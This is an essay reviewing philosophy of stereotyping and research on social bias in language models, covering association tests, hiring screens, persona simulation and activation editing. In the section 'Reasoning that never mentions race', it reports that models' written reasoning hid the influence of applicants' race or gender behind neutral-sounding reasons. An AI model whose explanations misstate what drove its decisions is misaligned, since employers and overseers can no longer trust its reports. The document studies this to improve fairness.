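Critics object that a belief's justification should depend on how likely it is to be true, not on whom it might hurt. One compromise is to accept the 95% estimate without concluding that this man is an attendant. That works for the woman at the club, who can ask him or look for a uniform. It protects a patient less, because a triage program has to recommend an urgency level even if it draws no conclusion about the patient. The important questions are then how the program uses the estimate and what other evidence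 it could have collected.

Jessie Munton argues in *Beyond Accuracy* (2019) that someone can reason badly with an accurate generalisation by applying it to the wrong people or in the wrong circumstances. In the stretcher example, Reds do lead only 30% of the time, but anyone who used this figure to predict what two Reds would do together, or what would happen after the rule changed, would make bad predictions. This criticism doesn't assume that moral stakes affect evidence, so it should persuade people who reject Basu's view. It also explains why an accurate frequency can encourage the mistake that Haslanger attributes to generics.

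Erin Beeghly doubts that another common criticism of stereotyping, that it fails to treat people as individuals, explains what is wrong with it in every case. A doctor who checks an eighty-year-old's heart because of her age draws a conclusion from her group but hardly wrongs her. Beeghly prefers a neutral definition, which leaves open whether a particular instance of stereotyping is wrong. That seems better for AI systems, since a ban on every inference from age or sex would rule out much ordinary medicine. A hospital should then ask whether age still predicts anything once the program has a patient's blood pressure and test results, and whether using age could make the pattern worse, as it does for Fryer and Jackson's workers.

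### What the speaker is committed to

A program that calls a patient "elderly" is committed to her being old enough to count as elderly in its listeners' use of the word. It may also be committed to consequences that convention attaches to a label. If a letting agency's AI says that an applicant is legally an adult, it can't deny that she is old enough to sign a lease, though it can deny that she is mature. Neither label commits a speaker to a claim about how common other traits are in the group, and such a claim wouldn't commit anyone to a view about the group's nature. Slurs like "Boche" are the exception, because describing somebody with one expresses contempt, whether the contempt is part of the word's meaning or only its tone.

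Speakers are responsible for more than the literal meaning of their words. "An elderly driver hit a cyclist" doesn't state that the driver's age contributed to the collision, but most listeners will assume it did, since the speaker chose to mention it. A program that writes such reports should include the driver's age if it is relevant, and explain how. If the cyclist ran a red light, the report should mention that.

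## Do language models draw stereotyped inferences from social labels?

A language model told that a patient is "elderly" may infer that she is confused, even if the speaker doesn't believe that. The model learned the word from text whose writers often drew such conclusions, and it may still draw them after its developers have trained it to deny the stereotype. Researchers have tested for such inferences by giving models explicit labels, indirect cues such as a name or a dialect, and questions whose right answer depends on group membership.

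### Rejecting a stereotype and using it anyway

GPT-4 overwhelmingly disagrees with statements such as "women are bad at managing people". In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked it to write short profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, and then say which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which a workshop on management. GPT-4 still tended to assign the management workshop to Ben.

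This was one of many decision tasks in a study of eight models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. The study also included a word association test, based on one in which psychologists time how quickly people sort words into pairs of categories. The preprint, *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024), gives the instructions. The model sees a shuffled list of words and has to write one of two labels after each. The score is

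share of the first set of words given the stereotyped label + share of the second set given the other label − 1.

A score of 0 means no bias either way, and 1 means that every word followed the stereotype. In one example, GPT-4 wrote "girl" after five of seven humanities subjects and "boy" after five of seven sciences, for a score of 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. In another, it wrote "white" after all eight pleasant words and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones, for a score of 1.

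On average, the models leaned towards the stereotype in both tests, but less strongly in their decisions than in their associations. They refused about 20% of the decision tasks but none of the association tests. This fits the idea that training had taught them to avoid questions that look like discrimination, which a list of words doesn't.

A score of 1 may be less extreme than it sounds. The test doesn't let a model answer "neither", and the words fall into two obvious sets. Once a model has written "white" after "marvelous", the most consistent continuation is to write it after "superb" and "glorious" too. Sixteen matching answers may therefore come from one slight preference at the start of the list. The test shows which way a model leans without other information, but it shows little about how much evidence would overcome that leaning.

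A low score doesn't rule out bias either. Names of Asian and Hispanic origin showed no bias in the association test, yet GPT-4 tended to recommend candidates with such names for lower-status jobs. *A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models* (2026), which also adapts a psychological test, finds that only some models show such associations. It warns against treating neutral-looking output as proof that a model has no bias.

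### When "black" might be a colour

The racial bias in the association test was strongest with the word "black", which is also a colour. A model could link "black" with "tragic" because of phrases like "black cloud" and "black mood", without associating Black people with tragedy.

*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of Llama 3 70B. The base version was trained only to predict text, and Meta trained the aligned version further to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. When asked directly, the base version endorsed 49.6% of statements linking "black" with guilt, weapons or unpleasantness, and the aligned version endorsed 8.1%. The researchers also asked both versions to pair "black" and "white" with words such as "wallet" and "revolver". An unbiased model would pair "black" with the negative word half the time. The base version did so 64.1% of the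 time and the aligned version 91.4%.

The researchers then made the meaning of the words clearer for the aligned version:

| What the aligned model had to pair with good and bad words | Bad word went to the "black" side |
|---|---|
| "Black" and "white" | 91.4% |
| "Black" and "white", marked as colours | 93.6% |
| Names such as DeShawn and Jake | 38.5% |

So the model treated the bare words almost exactly like colours, and with names it showed a slight tendency in the opposite direction. Much of the 91.4% may therefore reflect the model's associations with colours. Sun and colleagues count an association as biased whenever a reader could plausibly take it as racial, whatever the speaker meant. That is a reasonable standard for judging the effect on readers, but meeting it doesn't show that the model inferred anything from a person's race.

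The researchers used the smaller Llama 3 8B to study how a model represented the ambiguous words. They copied its activations for "black" and "white" from the pairing task into a question about whether a masked word referred to race or colour, and measured which answer became more likely. Positive scores indicate colour and negative scores indicate race. The aligned model scored 0.188 for the ambiguous words, 0.189 for words marked as colours and −0.345 for names. The base model scored −0.022 for the ambiguous words, so it didn't clearly favour either meaning. Sun and colleagues propose that training taught the model to be careful about race, but that this caution isn't triggered when the model doesn't detect that race might be involved.

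If that is right, getting the model to represent "black" and "white" as racial terms should reduce the bias. When the researchers replaced the activations for the two words with activations recorded from the phrase "Race: black and white", stereotyped pairings fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. In a second experiment, they trained the model on 431 examples that treated the words as racial terms, and the figure fell to 42.4%.

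The first experiment is cleaner because the training examples in the second also mentioned unequal treatment and corporate bias, so the model may have learned to be wary of discrimination as well as to read "black" as a race. Sun and colleagues also conclude that it works best to train only the model's early layers, which gave 42.3%, compared with 58.7% for the late layers. But those figures are almost equally far from the unbiased 50%. Another test gives better evidence for training the early layers: the model failed to give a clear answer to 3.7% of questions after early-layer training and 17.4% after late-layer training. The small model also isn't a close match for the large one, since it endorsed 61.1% of the openly stereotyped statements before the researchers changed it.

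Even so, when the aligned model clearly represented race from the names, it did not make the stereotyped pairing more often than chance. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a racial category automatically brings the stereotype with it.

### What changes when a model reasons first

A model that writes out its reasoning has another opportunity to notice what a task is about. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, gave newer models the association test for 15 of the stereotypes that had shown consistent bias in the earlier study, with 50 runs for each. The average scores were:

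| Models | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, compared with o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

These associations persisted in models released a year or more after GPT-4 (first column). Reasoning removed more than two thirds of the bias in Claude and almost none in Gemini or Llama. The Claude result is the most informative because the researchers switched reasoning on and off in the same model. The OpenAI comparison involves two models that may differ in other ways, and the researchers only instructed Llama to think step by step.

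Reasoning made the most difference to associations between race and guilt, which most people recognise as a harmful stereotype. It made almost no difference for skin tone, tested with words like "dark" and "light", or for body weight, tested with words like "fat" and "thin". These words all have everyday uses that don't involve people, which fits Sun and colleagues' explanation.

Apsel and Jones also tested words with no social content. "Cause" is neutral, but people mostly write about causing damage or illness, so the word picks up a negative association. Reasoning didn't reduce associations of this kind, so it doesn't seem to weaken every association a model learns from word patterns. More likely, models like Claude detect social stereotypes while reasoning and correct for them, as they were trained to do.

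A social label alone doesn't determine whether a model gives a stereotyped answer, because the same model, given the same labels and wording, can answer differently depending on whether it reasons first. But a system that relies on detecting stereotypes will miss the ones it doesn't recognise.

### Speaking as a member of a group

Some researchers and companies use language models in place of survey participants, telling the model to answer as, say, a woman or a person with impaired vision. They want the label to change the answer, but the model may have learned about the group mostly from descriptions by people outside it.

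*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compared answers from four models with those of 3,200 people in the United States. It covered 16 identities and collected 100 answers to each question from every group. Some people answered as themselves, and others answered as they imagined a member of another group would. If a model has picked up outsiders' ideas of a group, its answers should be closer to the imitations than to the members' own answers.

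The models' answers were often closer to the imitations than to what members of the group said themselves. The researchers compared answers to "What is it like to be [identity] in American society today?" using six measures of similarity for each of the four models, or 24 comparisons for each group. The models were significantly closer to the imitations in 18 comparisons for people with impaired vision, 16 for non-binary people and 23 for White people. Asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 began by mentioning that it couldn't fully see pictures of crowds at the border. Few people would mention their eyesight when asked about immigration policy, but someone who knew only the label might. The researchers found no such effect on more constrained tasks, such as judging whether a message was offensive.

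The study also tested names in place of the labels. People sign their writing with a name, not with "a Black man", so a name should lead a model towards what members of the group have written themselves. For Black men and women, names usually brought the answers closer to those of real members of the group, with some exceptions, such as Llama 2's answers for Black men. Names made less difference for White men and women.

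The study also found that models flatten groups by giving much less varied answers than real members do. When the researchers sorted the answers into five categories, 100 answers from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 typically covered only three. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson attribute this to training that rewards the most likely text. They tried to reduce the flattening by raising the models' temperature, which makes the choice of each token more random. At a temperature of 1.4, GPT-4 was writing nonsense, and its answers were still less varied in meaning than people's. The researchers didn't test whether names reduce flattening.

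I doubt that the labels cause the flattening. In another part of the study, the researchers asked models for a range of reactions to invented products and situations, and prompts with no identity tended to produce the narrowest range. Demographic labels widened it, and random personas, made of details such as a pet's name and a favourite meal, usually widened it more. The models probably give narrow answers on any subject. Flattening does more harm when the answers are supposed to represent a group, because readers may conclude that its members all think alike.

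All four models date from 2023, and two of them are small. Newer models might do better, but Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson expect both problems to last as long as developers train models to predict the most likely text, using data that rarely includes information about who wrote it.

### Dialects, colleges and names

A model can respond to a person's group even if nobody mentions it. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested this with dialect in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*. Models read text in African American English or standard American English, with no mention of the speaker's race, and judged the speakers of African American English more harshly. The study, published in *Nature*, was an early sign that removing openly racist statements from a model's output would not be enough to remove its racial bias.

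More recent models still connect ways of speaking with ethnic groups. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) tested seven models on Straattaal, a variety of Dutch that developed among speakers of several ethnic backgrounds. The models had to match Straattaal and standard Dutch words with names typical of people with or without a migration background. All seven connected Straattaal with the names typical of people with a migration background, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 most strongly and Qwen3-30B only slightly.

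Naming the language varieties and ethnic groups in the prompt raised the scores further, close to the maximum for the larger models. Making race explicit had the opposite effect in Sun and colleagues' test. This may be because developers train models to refuse to link Black people with guns, while linking Straattaal with people who have a migration background may be accurate. Once the prompt names the groups, the task is close to a question about who speaks Straattaal. A high score therefore shows that a model can infer someone's likely background from the way they talk, which is only the first step of a stereotyped inference. The test doesn't measure whether the model would then treat the speaker differently.

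Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, measured whether models treat job applicants differently by race and gender. Models screened real résumés from the information technology sector and decided whom to interview. The researchers varied only the name at the top, so the same résumé seemed to come from a Black or White, male or female applicant. Every prompt included one of four warnings against discrimination. When the prompt described the task simply, the warnings worked, and interview rates for Black and White applicants differed by less than two percentage points in the four open models tested.

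The researchers then added details an employer might include, such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With details about Meta, the gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points, and GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Having the models explain their reasoning before deciding removed those three gaps, but a gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

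The gaps were consistently in favour of Black applicants over White ones and women over men. Bai and colleagues found the reverse in GPT-4, which tended to recommend the Black candidate as a secretary and the White candidate as an executive. Their task was very different, since GPT-4 wrote the profiles itself and had to give one job to each candidate. The warnings may also have made the newer models overcorrect. The researchers suspected that the passages about diversity in Meta's description caused the gap, but it remained when they deleted those passages.

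A preference for Black applicants need not involve a stereotype. A model could rate two applicants equally and still favour the Black applicant to make up for past discrimination. These results show that group membership affected decisions despite instructions that it shouldn't.

Removing the names wouldn't solve the problem. In a further experiment, anonymous résumés listed membership of an alumni network at one of four colleges. Models preferred applicants from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, to those from Georgetown and Emory. Race was probably a large part of the reason, because changing the models' internal representation of race greatly reduced the preference, though the colleges also differ in other ways.

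A model can therefore treat people differently by group even without a label. Deleting "elderly" from a hospital's records would not prevent this, because a triage program could still infer a patient's age from her medicines or from a first name that was popular in 1940.

### Reasoning that never mentions race

Karvonen and Marks also checked whether the models' written reasoning revealed the influence of race or gender. In settings where interview rates differed significantly, they searched the reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o review it. Neither method found any mention of race or gender as a reason. They then examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet, a model trained to reason at length, changed its decision when the applicant's apparent race or gender changed. Its reasoning never acknowledged that influence either.

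Some of those 63 decisions may have changed by chance, leaving the explanations nothing to acknowledge. But chance doesn't explain a 10 or 11 point difference in interview rates. The explanations gave neutral-sounding reasons, such as an applicant's experience, that could have supported either decision. This resembles Claude 3.5 Haiku's false claim that it carried the one, but here an employer would have to compare many pairs of matching résumés to find the problem.

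A model that doesn't mention a category may therefore not have used it, may have used it without reporting it, or, as with Llama's "black", may not have recognised that it was relevant. Someone who reads only the output can't tell which of these happened.

### Questions where the group matters

In the cases so far, an ideal model would have ignored the group, but sometimes a model must consider the group to answer correctly. For example, American law allows a synagogue to consider religion when it hires an executive director to plan its policies, although most employers may not. A model that had learned never to treat religious groups differently would get this wrong.

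Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, wrote 16,000 multiple-choice questions to test whether models can tell when a difference matters. The questions come in eight sets. Four are about facts, such as American discrimination law or which groups are overrepresented in an occupation. The other four depend on values, such as whether a particular group should benefit from affirmative action. In half of each set, the right answer distinguishes between two groups, and in the other half it treats them alike. The researchers calculated two scores:

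difference awareness = correct answers where the groups differ / all questions where they differ

contextual awareness = correct answers where the groups differ / (those correct answers + questions where the model distinguished between groups it should have treated alike)

Suppose a model correctly answers 600 of 1,000 questions where the groups differ, and wrongly distinguishes between the groups in 300 of 1,000 questions where they don't. Its difference awareness is 0.60 and its contextual awareness is 600/900, or 0.67. Guessing would score one third on both. A model that always treated groups alike would have a difference awareness of 0.

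That model would score well on most other fairness tests. Wang, Phan and colleagues reviewed 37 earlier sets of fairness questions and found that 32 rewarded treating groups identically. Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o were the fairest of the ten models on two popular tests of that kind, scoring at least 0.95 out of 1, but they rarely scored above 0.75 on the new questions. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness.

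The researchers then added instructions that other studies had used to reduce bias, such as telling the model not to rely on stereotypes. These lowered difference awareness in nearly every case. A model that had correctly said that women were overrepresented in an occupation could then say that neither sex was. The effect was larger on questions about values, where a lower score may mean only that a model disagrees with the researchers about affirmative action. The factual questions are better evidence, because the instructions made some of those answers false.

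Prompts that encouraged models to notice differences raised difference awareness on the questions about values, but the models then also distinguished between groups they should have treated alike. No single instruction about groups seems to work, because a model has to judge in each case whether to treat them differently.

None of the questions were about medicine, but Wang, Phan and colleagues cite work by Zink and others, who found that clinical formulas that account for race can correct for racial disparities better than those that ignore it. An instruction to avoid stereotypes could similarly cause harm in triage if it led a program to ignore older patients' higher risk of heart attack.

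One of their results appears to conflict with *Aligned but Blind*. In five models for which they had the base version, training to follow instructions improved both scores, while Sun and colleagues found that such training made Llama less aware of race. But the questions used for those scores name the groups, so a model doesn't have to notice that an ambiguous word refers to one. Base models also tend to be worse at multiple-choice questions in general, which could explain much of the improvement. Both results can be true if training helps a model reason about groups named in a question but makes it less likely to think of groups that aren't named.

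### Editing the category out

Karvonen and Marks tried to remove the hiring bias by changing the models' activations. They recorded the average activations for descriptions of Black and White people, and for men and women, and took the difference between each pair of averages as a direction for race or gender. While the model read a résumé, they adjusted its activations at every layer and every token:

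**v**_new = **v** − (**v** · **u** − *b*) **u**,

where **v** is the list of activations, **u** is the direction for race, **v** · **u** measures how far the activations point that way, and *b* is the midpoint between the two groups. If White applicants averaged 2 on this measure and Black applicants averaged 6, for example, the edit would set every applicant to 4. It would do the same for gender and leave the rest of the activations alone.

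With the edit, racial gaps in the four open models were usually below one percentage point and always below 2.5. The researchers had found the directions using short, artificial descriptions that named or implied people's race and gender, yet the edit also worked on real résumés and on the college cues. Scores on a broad knowledge test fell by less than half a point in two models, and by 1.1 and 3.7 points in the two versions of Gemma 3. Nguyen and Tan had less success in an earlier attempt with a similar method, which removed about half the bias and carried over poorly to prompts with different wording.

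Karvonen and Marks reduced bias by hiding race from a model, while Sun and colleagues reduced it by making a model more aware of race. Both approaches probably worked because the models were making different mistakes. The résumé screeners detected the applicant's race and used it in their decisions, so removing that information helped. Llama linked the word "black" with guns without interpreting it as a reference to race, and making it more aware of race triggered the caution it had learned in training. Developers need to find out which mistake a model is making before they choose a remedy.

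The hiring experiment is partial evidence that a model can have a category without acting on it. The edited models could still compare applicants' skills, and their overall interview rates stayed about the same in settings where they had shown no bias before. But while the edit is on, the model can't tell the groups apart along that direction. The edit prevents the inference by removing much of the category, whereas a fair-minded person can know an applicant's race and ignore it. A program that had to answer questions about discrimination law would still need the category.

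A better test would apply the edit while a model answers Wang, Phan and colleagues' factual questions about race and gender. If the answers stayed correct and the hiring gap stayed near zero, the model would be storing facts about the groups separately from whatever biases its decisions. If the answers got worse, developers could still use the edit for hiring and switch it off for legal questions, but somebody would have to decide whether the group matters for each kind of task.
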